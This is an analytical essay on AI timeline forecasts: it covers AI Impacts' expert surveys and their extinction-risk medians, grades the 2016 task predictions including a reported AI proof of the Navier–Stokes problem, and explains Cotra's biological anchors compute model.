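Adamczewski also took the median respondent's probability for each year, instead of the average. The average gives little weight to differences between small probabilities. If one person forecasts 10% and another 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second person instead forecasts 0.1%, which is ten times lower, the average only falls to 5.05%. Medians also prevent a minority of skeptics from stretching out the end of the curve, which doesn't reach an 80% chance of FAOL until 2843 with the original method. Still, he had "very low" confidence that medians were an improvement, and chose them mainly because they give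 the same result whether one combines probabilities or years.

His most consequential choice was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and combine them with equal weight. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He did this partly because of how people were using the survey. Of the 20 publications he looked at that cited the 2023 results, 6 gave only the much earlier HLMI date, 1 gave both dates and 13 gave neither. A combined date makes it harder for people to pick the answer they prefer, but there is no particular reason to think that 2073 is more accurate than 2047 or 2116.

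He also recommended showing how much respondents disagree. The narrow band around the curve in AI Impacts' charts shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of opinions. In the reanalysis, the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance between 1% and 60%. Opinion on FAOL alone was even more divided. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents had probabilities near zero and many others had probabilities near 100%, with fewer in between, so an average near 50% doesn't describe either group.

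### Results of the four rounds

AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the team wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and analyzed 1,580 of them, after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The response rate was 10%, down from 15% in 2023 and a somewhat higher rate in 2016.

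The table uses Portfolio's figures for 2024 and Grace and colleagues' figures for the earlier rounds. Each date is when the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round. The one-year difference doesn't matter here and may come from the new code Adamczewski wrote for the analysis.

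The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. Grace and colleagues tested whether the change could be due to chance, using only respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing, and found that it very probably wasn't. Across 32 more specific tasks that appeared in both rounds, the 50% date became only one year earlier on average.

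The HLMI date has moved earlier in every round. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable, so a long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that they react too slowly to new evidence. Three revisions, one of them tiny, are too few to show this, and the FAOL date moved later before it moved earlier. But the latest HLMI date was 21 months old when AI Impacts published it, so it predates most of the recent progress in AI.

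The average also hides differences between groups. In the first three rounds, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had been undergraduates in North America. The combined forecast covers a wide range of dates. In 2023 it gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037.

AI Impacts also asks respondents to judge the argument that, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in 2022 and 2023 thought this argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. In a separate question, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that the pace of technological progress would increase dramatically within 2 years of HLMI and an 80% chance that it would within 30. Those medians were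 the same in 2016, so researchers had moved their forecasts of HLMI earlier without changing their view of how soon progress would speed up afterward.

### Why jobs come decades after tasks

In all four rounds, researchers have put FAOL more than fifty years after HLMI. Yet FAOL should arrive by the time HLMI does, or very soon after, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job.

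AI Impacts assigned respondents to the two questions at random, so the groups should have had about the same opinions, though no individual necessarily contradicted herself. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They point out that they told only the HLMI group to assume that science will continue without major disruption. That seems unlikely to explain a seventy-year gap, unless respondents thought a long disruption was very likely. They also note that the FAOL question comes after questions about particular occupations. This seems a more promising explanation, since someone who has just thought of the job that will be hardest to automate has a reason to give a late date. The word "occupation" may also make people think of customers, laws and employers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

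The team also estimated a date by asking people how far their own area of AI had progressed toward human-level performance since they started working in it, and extending that rate into the future. If an area had covered a third of the distance in the ten years someone had worked in it, for example, it would need twenty more. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This isn't strong evidence for the HLMI date, because each person estimated progress in only one area, and human-level performance in one area is a much lower bar than human-level performance in everything.

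The gap suggests that many researchers don't have a settled date in mind but work out an answer when asked, and that their answer depends on what the question brings to mind. Adamczewski notes that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" for this reason. Changes between survey rounds are easier to interpret than any single date because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical, so its effects should partly cancel out.

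### The questions about extinction

AI Impacts asks every respondent about the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity. Respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the medians were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. They don't add up to 100% because AI Impacts calculated each median separately. The median for extremely bad was also 5% in 2022 and 2023.

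Each respondent also gets one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." They estimate either the chance that future AI advances will cause this, the chance that AI advances will cause it within the next 100 years, or the chance that it will happen because people can't control advanced AI systems. In 2023 the median answer was 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the other two.

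These medians can't all be right. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from that cause can't be more likely than one from any AI-related cause. Respondents may have given the higher figure because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The difference between the groups was also smaller than it looks. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from one popular answer to the next. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave a chance of at least 10%, and when that share is near half, a change of a few percentage points is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

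The same caution applies to the increase in 2024. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, and that the average was 18.3%. Among the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Because 51% is barely more than half, a slightly different sample could have brought the median back down.

Many respondents were both hopeful and worried about HLMI. In 2023, 68% thought it was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

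*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a roughly comparable survey from late 2019, in which Zhang and colleagues asked similar questions of machine-learning researchers, some of whom had taken part in 2016. The median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 2% chance, less than half of AI Impacts' figure. The researchers also expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. For example, the 50% date for AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller was 2034, compared with 2059 in 2016. In AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, by contrast, 15 of the 18 tasks also included in 2016 had later dates than before.

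These differences are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues used a lower bar for HLMI, machines that could do ["every or almost every task"] that people can do now, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang's team also changed the wording of many other questions. At the least, the 5% median depends partly on who asks and how.

### Who does not answer

Most invited researchers ignore the survey, and critics suspect that those who respond are unusually worried about AI. Grace replies that the response rate is normal, since earlier research suggests that about 10% is typical when organizers invite more than 20,000 people. Grace also argues that few people leave because of the questions about risk. In 2023, about 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none of them, but they could see only the first three pages, and of those only the third mentions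 extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

Her best evidence comes from how much respondents had already thought about the subject. Only 10.3% said they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could be AI safety specialists. Among those who had thought about these impacts only a little or very little, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was also 5%, so removing everyone with more than a passing interest would not change the median.

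This shows that committed safety researchers aren't the reason the median is 5%, but it doesn't show what the 85% of invited researchers who didn't respond think. Someone who considers the questions silly may have thought little about the subject and may also delete the email. Grace knows of a few people who didn't take part because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people could make up as much as 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely. She also accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part.

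In 2023, AI Impacts checked some other differences between respondents and non-respondents by looking up details of people who hadn't responded. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to take part, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to take part. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher chances of extinction, so correcting for their lower response rate would move the survey's results in those directions.

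The effect of nonresponse depends on which result we use. In 2024, 10% of the people contacted responded, and 51% of those who answered the extinction questions put the chance at 10% or more. If 45% of the nonrespondents would have given an answer that high, the overall share would be about 46%, and the median would fall below 10%. If only 25% would have, the overall share would still be about 28%. A small bias could therefore make the median wrong, but even with a large bias, thousands of published AI researchers would still see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

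The sample also probably has too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies have published less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts acknowledges this. It may make the dates too late. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more skeptical that AI could cause explosive growth. Company researchers see unpublished systems before anyone else does, which is a reason to give their views more weight. But they may have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress, and their employers profit if other people expect it too.

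Some critics also suspect that AI Impacts writes its survey to please the people who fund research on AI risk. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which reduces bias. Readers can check the survey themselves because AI Impacts has published the questions and the 2023 data, which Adamczewski has reanalyzed.

### Do the percentages mean anything?

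Other critics accept that the survey reports researchers' opinions accurately, but doubt that the opinions tell us anything about the future. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to claims such as a senior Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. She argues that the number makes the claim sound scientific and authoritative, but has no data behind it. No one has a record of comparable cases from which to calculate a base rate, and no one can check whether people who say 10% are calibrated.

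Grace concedes much of this. In the FAQ she says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that people should treat them as rough estimates that need more careful research. She and her colleagues also acknowledge in their paper that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting. But she gives two reasons to ask them anyway. The first is that the survey shows some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, which people used to deny. The second is that governments have to guess about the future when they decide whether to speed up or regulate a technology, and she thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

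Her first reason is convincing because it depends only on the survey accurately reporting what researchers believe. The second is weaker because the survey doesn't show that researchers' guesses are better than the alternatives. A government that has to guess could use the survey, but it could also consult people with good forecasting records or study how AI might cause harm. The researchers' disagreement also makes the numbers harder to use. In December 2024 a quarter of respondents gave a chance of 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes from this in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that "the field can't agree on anything."

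People may also say 5% when they mean something much smaller. Few people have practice distinguishing 1% from 0.001%, and someone who thinks extinction is barely possible might choose 5% because it sounds small. This could account for many of the 5% answers, and it is a good reason not to multiply the median by the world's population to estimate expected deaths. But people who mean "almost impossible" are unlikely to say 25%, and about a quarter of respondents in 2024 gave an answer at least that high.

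## How the researchers' dated predictions turned out

The researchers put HLMI and FAOL decades away, but they expected AI to do many of ESPAI's narrower tasks much sooner. The 2016 round included 32 of these tasks. AI Impacts kept them all in later rounds and added seven in 2023. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the researchers gave 20 of the original 32 at least a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years. Those ten years had passed by the summer of 2026, so we can begin to grade these predictions.

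AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not any lab wants to. A published system that does the task shows that it is feasible, but if nobody has published one, the task may be too hard for AI or the labs may have been working on something else.

In a blog post for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Levermore (2023) judged which of the 32 tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. The table uses his verdicts up to that date, and the text below explains the later verdicts. Grace and colleagues show most of the 2023 dates only as points on charts, so the table gives a year by which each one falls.

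| Task | 50% date in 2016 round | 50% date in 2023 round | Achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outplay the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | By 2028 | Not by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 2022 | By 2033 | Not by February 2023 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent but untrained person | 2024 | By 2028 | Not by February 2023, almost certainly since |
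| Write simple Python programs from a specification and examples | 2024 | By 2028 | Yes |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades in high school | 2026 | By 2028 | Not by February 2023, almost certainly since |
| Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | 2027 | By 2028 | Disputable |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 2034 | By 2033 | Not by February 2023 |
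| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | By 2033 | Almost certainly |
| Build a website from scratch that takes payments | Not asked | By 2028 | Probably |
| Download an open language model and fine-tune it | Not asked | By 2028 | Probably |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | Not asked | After 2047 | Claimed in September 2026 |

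### Where the wording leaves room for dispute

The essay has to earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. In early 2023 a reader gave a 5 or 6 to an essay by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Levermore considered that just short of a high mark. He later thought that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, met the standard, though he hadn't looked closely. In 2016 plagiarism detectors searched for copied text. Schools now also use software that tries to recognize AI writing. If that counts as plagiarism detection, the task is harder than the one respondents had in mind.

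The translation task covers "most types of text" and most popular languages. Today's language models almost certainly meet that standard for ordinary text, but a skeptic could cite poetry or legal contracts as exceptions, and the question doesn't define "most."

The feasibility rule matters more for the song. In 2023 an anonymous musician released "Heart on My Sleeve", which imitated Drake and the Weeknd well enough to spread widely, but a person had written and sung it and used AI only to change the voice. Programs can now generate whole songs, but their makers have legal reasons not to let them copy a named star. AI Impacts' definition depends on what is feasible, so a company's refusal to imitate Taylor Swift doesn't show that its program couldn't do it.

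The two programming tasks from 2023 are to build a payment site from scratch and to fine-tune a model. The site must include a "secure payment integration". Most human developers would connect their site to an existing payment company, and the question doesn't specify whether that counts as building from scratch or who checks the security. Fine-tuning means giving an existing model further training, and any improvement on one benchmark chosen in advance would be enough. AI coding agents routinely do both kinds of work, so the main doubt is how strictly to read "without more input from humans".

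The Go question is about learning efficiently. According to the survey's note, DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and the champion Lee Sedol about 50,000 in his life, so the task requires roughly a 2,000-fold improvement. A lab could dispute whether games that a program simulates internally count toward the limit. The forecast date also depends on the method used. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance after 8.5 years, around the end of 2024, which has passed, while the combined curve for both groups reaches 50% only after 17.6 years, about eight years from now.

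### A score for the 2016 round

Levermore graded only the fixed-probabilities group, because none of the dates the fixed-years group was asked about had arrived. In the survey, a task was feasible if a lab could build a system to do it within a year, so he counted anything publicly achieved by February 2023 as feasible by February 2022, about five and a half years after the survey.

For each task, he used as the forecast the highest of the three probabilities whose date had passed, or 10% if none had. The median respondent gave laundry folding a 10% chance within 2 years, 50% within 5.5 and 90% within 10. Only the first two dates had passed, so he counted the forecast as 50%. He judged that no robot had met the standard, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 for that task. The average across all 32 tasks was 0.21.

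| Probability by the scoring date | Tasks | Achieved | Sum of Brier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Six surprises account for about 70% of the total penalty. By February 2023 AI could write simple Python, transcribe speech as well as a typical person, construct a video of a scene from a new angle, explain its moves in a game, and answer both open-ended factual questions and questions with no settled answer. The median respondent had given each an even chance of happening within ten years.

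Levermore thought his rounding was unfair to the researchers, because it counted a task halfway between its 10% and 50% dates as 10%. The rounding has only a small effect. If we instead draw straight lines between the three points and read off the probability at five and a half years, the score is 0.22. If those probabilities were exactly right, we would expect a score of about 0.15.

He also tested whether the researchers' forecasts were generally too late or too early. Multiplying the predicted time to every task by 1.5 gave a score of 0.27, and dividing it by 1.5 gave 0.29. With a factor of 1.2, the scores were 0.25 and 0.24. The original forecasts scored better than all four, so their timing was about right overall.

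It is less clear whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got a score of 0.31, much worse than the real one. He concluded that the researchers had some sense of which areas would move fastest. But he shuffled the forecasts only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27. A forecaster who gave every task the researchers' average probability, about 29%, would have scored 0.22, practically the same as the researchers.

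All these differences are small compared with the effect of a few doubtful verdicts. Levermore's first version gave a score of 0.19, which rose to 0.21 after he changed his verdicts on two tasks, playing StarCraft and explaining moves in a game. The StarCraft change can't have made any difference, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, but changing the verdict on a task forecast at 10% moves the average by 0.025. If he had counted translation and the school essay as feasible by February 2023, which is plausible given how soon GPT-4 appeared, the score would have been 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything.

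### Adding up the probabilities

A simpler test, which needs no scoring rule, compares the number of tasks achieved with the number expected. If someone gives ten tasks a 30% chance each, we should expect about three to happen. Levermore estimated by eye the probability the researchers had given each of the 32 tasks, and these added up to about 9 expected by the scoring date. He counted 10 that had happened, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15 because some cases were doubtful. Reading the probabilities off straight lines instead gives an expected total of 9.2.

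That is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks, because the tasks were not independent. If they had been, a perfectly calibrated group would usually have come within two or three tasks of its expected total, and 10 would be a reassuring result. But training very large language models on text made several of the tasks feasible at about the same time. If ten tasks each have a 30% chance because they all need the same breakthrough, the expected number achieved is three, but the actual number will be either zero or ten. A forecaster can get every probability right and miss the total badly, or be wrong about most of the tasks and still get the total right because her errors cancel.

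Something like that happened here.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Expected by February 2023 | Achieved by February 2023 | Expected by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Controlling a robot body | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Language, images, sound, code, mathematics and physics | 22 | 5.1 | 9 | 11.3 |
| All | 32 | 9.2 | 10 | 18.4 |

The researchers expected too much of game-playing programs and too little of almost everything software could do with text, sound and images. Levermore noticed the same split and wondered whether it would last. It probably has in the largest group of tasks. Counting translation, the essay and the Putnam would bring the number of tasks achieved in that group to twelve, which is already more than the researchers expected by mid-2026, and there is a good case for counting several others. In games and robotics, AI would have needed to achieve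 seven of the ten tasks to keep up with the forecast.

The 2026 column includes only answers from the fixed-probabilities group. The other half of the respondents, the fixed-years group, gave a probability for ten years ahead, and those forecasts came due in the summer of 2026. Their total may be lower. For a song good enough for the American Top 40, the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance within ten years, while the median chance in the fixed-years group was 27.5%. Levermore compared the two groups on ten tasks and found that the fixed-years answers were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

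### Tasks that researchers expected too soon

The clearest case is Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. The median respondent gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best players at new levels within six years. Levermore judged in 2023 that this had not happened. The respondents also gave AI at least a 50% chance, by then, of playing StarCraft II as well as the best players and of outperforming novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. Levermore judged that AI had done neither.

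The survey began in May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and that success may have led researchers to expect quick victories in other games. Labs then moved much of their effort to language, which makes the game forecasts hard to grade. A well-funded lab that spent a year on Angry Birds might well have succeeded. Under a strict reading of the feasibility rule, one could argue that some of these tasks became feasible on time without anyone demonstrating it. But the researchers probably knew that labs lose interest in games, so it is fair to count their confidence against them at least in part.

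Robotics is a better test because companies have strong commercial reasons to try. The researchers gave a 50% chance that robots would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by 2022. Robots folded clothes in demonstrations in 2024 and 2025, but more slowly than an employee. By 2023 the researchers had moved their date for laundry later, along with their date for automating truck driving, which was 2027 in the 2016 round.

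A later date doesn't always mean that respondents changed their minds, though. AI Impacts kept asking about tasks even if its own staff thought AI had already achieved them, and its combined forecast can't give a date in the past. The date for Angry Birds was 2019, so it had to be later in the 2023 survey whatever respondents thought. This partly explains why 15 of 18 tasks had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. It doesn't explain the change for truck driving, because that task's earlier date, 2027, was still in the future.

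### The unsolved mathematics problem

The researchers' largest miss so far is in mathematics. In 2023 AI Impacts asked them when an AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, could "solve one without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date for this task was later than the 50% date for HLMI, which was 2047. In the December 2024 round, the date for the mathematics task was reportedly about 2054.

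On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal AI system had solved the problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's proof shows that it can, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The company had begun its attempt only a week earlier. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nearly 100 agents, or copies of the system, first worked for about 50 hours on a question about a related set of equations. Roughly 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes and produced the proof in 88 hours.

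Another model spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. A proof that passes this check is very unlikely to contain a mistake in its reasoning. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the prize problem.

In the week of the announcement, nobody outside OpenAI had verified the proof, and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) still treated the problem as solved on the first day, though it noted a controversy. By September 22, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but found its 166 pages very hard to read. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been difficult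 to gain any human understanding from it. The survey question requires only a solution, so an unreadable proof would count. A question that required the prize to be awarded might never resolve, since OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the money.

If the proof holds up, the fairest verdict is that AI has done the task, though a skeptic could still argue about the survey's phrase "without more input from humans". People at OpenAI chose the problem, picked easier questions for the agents to try first and decided when to use a hundred times as many agents. International Business Times also reports that the company started after hearing rumors that two researchers, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had settled a related problem. Choosing a promising problem is a real contribution. Martin Hairer, another mathematician, told NPR that everyone in the field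 had expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved. But the survey's wording assumes that people will set the task, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone helped with the proof itself.

AI settled a famous open problem in mathematics less than three years after the 2023 survey, in which researchers had given even odds of this only after more than 24 years. One early arrival doesn't refute a probabilistic forecast. Among 39 tasks, a calibrated forecaster should see about four arrive by the dates to which she gave a 10% chance, and the largest miss, picked out afterward, is weak evidence about the forecasts as a whole. The stronger evidence against the researchers is that their other mathematics forecasts were also too late. In 2016 they gave 2050 as the date when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. AI systems reached gold-medal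 standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, in 2025, and a system that can settle a famous open problem should have little trouble with the Putnam.

The researchers may have assumed that what is hardest for people would also be hardest for machines. In mathematics, unlike most other difficult subjects, a computer can check whether an answer is right, so a developer can let a system try a problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that work. Learning to do laundry this way is much slower, because each attempt takes a physical robot several minutes.

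The order of the dates is also odd, because HLMI covers mathematical research, yet the date for a Millennium problem is later. A somewhat later date would be reasonable if such problems needed far more than human ability, but people had already solved one of the seven and, according to NPR, were closing in on this one. As with HLMI and FAOL, different respondents answered each question, and their combined answers don't fit together well.

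### A 10% chance of HLMI by 2027

The 2023 round gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. The 2016 round gave the same chance by 2025, and the 2022 round gave it by 2029. The 2016 round's date has passed without HLMI. That forecast gave this outcome a 90% chance, so the outcome is almost no evidence of the forecast's quality.

If HLMI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, we will learn little more about the survey's accuracy. A reader who had trusted the survey and a skeptic's 1% forecast equally should lower her confidence in the survey only from 50% to 48%. If HLMI has arrived by then, she should raise it to 91%.

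If 2027 passes without HLMI, that is a reason to adjust the survey's forecasts for later years. The survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Without the first 10 percentage points, 40 remain out of a possible 90, so the chance by 2047 falls to 44%. The adjustment also gives less weight to the respondents who were most confident of an early date. Someone who had given HLMI a 90% chance by 2027 would count one-ninth as much in the new average as someone who had given it 10%. Anyone can use the published answers to do the same calculation for the narrower tasks whose dates have already passed.

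## Forecasting from computing power in the biological anchors report

The researchers whom AI Impacts surveys don't have to explain how they arrive at a date. A forecaster can instead start from the computation used to train AI systems. Developers train a neural network by running examples through it and adjusting its numbers, called parameters. Networks trained with more computation have generally been more capable. The forecaster can therefore estimate how much computation it would take to train a system with a given ability, project how much companies will be able to afford each year, and find the first year when they can afford enough.

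The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

AI Impacts had already worked on two parts of this calculation. In 2015 it estimated the computing power of the human brain at between 18 trillion and 640 trillion signals a second, based on the number of connections between neurons and how often signals cross them. Computers that could pass messages that fast performed very roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second (10¹⁶ is a 1 followed by 16 zeros).

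AI Impacts also found that the price of an operation on a graphics chip was falling tenfold about every 5, 10 or 17 years, depending on how one counts operations. Over 20 years, the fastest of these rates would make computing 10,000 times cheaper, and the slowest only 15 times.

### How much computation training would take

Cotra's central estimate was that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She assumed that engineers would do somewhat worse than evolution, so a transformative system would need about 10¹⁶ for each second of human-speed thought. To get from the cost of running such a system to the cost of training it, she used this formula:

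training computation = operations per second of thought × seconds of thought per example × number of examples

The number of examples a network needs depends on its size. Cotra assumed about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's connections, and extrapolated from existing networks to estimate how many examples a network that large would need.

Cotra was most uncertain about the length of a training example. A language model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but a system learning to master unfamiliar skills might have to work for months before anyone could tell how well it had done. She therefore made three versions of the estimate, in which a typical example lasts 32 seconds, 9 hours or a year. In the version with the shortest examples, each one takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the total of 10³¹ operations implies some 30 trillion examples.

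She called these comparisons "anchors" and added three more. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second by the billion seconds (32 years) a person takes to reach peak productivity, giving 10²⁴ operations. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI models learn much less efficiently than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for example, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading.

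The genome anchor assumes even longer examples, lasting from one to 32 years and typically about five, but a network with only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra estimated this total by assuming 10²¹ creatures the size of tiny worms, each performing 10⁴ operations a second, over 10¹⁶ seconds.

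| Anchor | Median training need with 2020 algorithms (operations) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short examples | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium examples | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long examples | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgments. She thought the lifetime anchor unlikely because it implied that companies could already have trained a transformative system for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had. The largest training run of 2019, which produced the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, used about 10²³ operations and cost about $1 million. Cotra ruled out any requirement below 10²³ operations and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime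 anchor's probability, which is why the table gives 10²⁸ and not 10²⁷.

### From a need to a year

At the price Cotra used for 2020, a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations, so a training run of 3 × 10³⁴ operations would have cost $300 quadrillion. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly the cost falls and spending rises. She projected that the operations a dollar buys would double every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the number of operations required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until the improvements reached a limit. Spending would rise quickly at first and then more slowly, as training runs began to take up a noticeable share of the economy.

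These three trends multiply together into what forecasters call effective computation. If a company can buy three times as many operations this year, and better algorithms make each one worth twice as much, effective computation has grown sixfold. With steady growth, the wait is:

years = log(need ÷ largest run so far) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Suppose training a transformative system would take 10³⁰ operations with today's algorithms, and the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶. The system would need 2,000 times as many operations as that run. If effective computation grows fifteenfold a year, the gap closes in about 2.8 years.

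| Yearly growth | Years until 10³⁰ | Years until 10³⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| 15-fold | 2.8 | 6.2 |

If computing power grows fifteenfold a year, raising the amount needed 10,000-fold adds only 3.4 years to the wait. Cutting growth to threefold a year makes the wait about two and a half times as long, whatever amount is needed. Errors in estimating that amount therefore matter more when growth is slow, and Cotra's uncertainty about it was far greater than 10,000-fold. Her lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, a difference of 11 years at fifteenfold growth and 27 at threefold.

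### Cotra's dates

The model gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Much of the remaining probability comes from Cotra's assumption that transformative AI won't arrive this century if even the evolution anchor is too low. She rounded the median to 2050, close to her overall view at the time, and gave a 15% chance by 2036.

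In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040 and her chance by 2036 to 35%, mainly because she now thought a less capable system would suffice. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. This also made it more plausible that short training examples would be enough. The two medians therefore describe somewhat different events, and only part of the ten-year change reflects new evidence about progress.

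She had also found that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as many useful operations as she had assumed for her starting point. At her projected rate, prices would take about eight years to fall that much.

In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts. She soon thought that her software engineering forecasts from the same month were much too conservative, and by the time she explained why in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she worked at METR.

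### How the inputs turned out

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander compared Cotra's inputs with what had happened since. His figures come from John Crox, who used Epoch AI's measurements to grade a later model by Tom Davidson. Davidson extended Cotra's approach to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson were both close on how fast spending would grow and hardware prices would fall, so they more or less anticipated the boom in data centers. Companies have also been letting training runs go on for longer, a smaller factor that both forecasters left out. With this factor included, the computation used in the largest runs grew about 3.6-fold a year.

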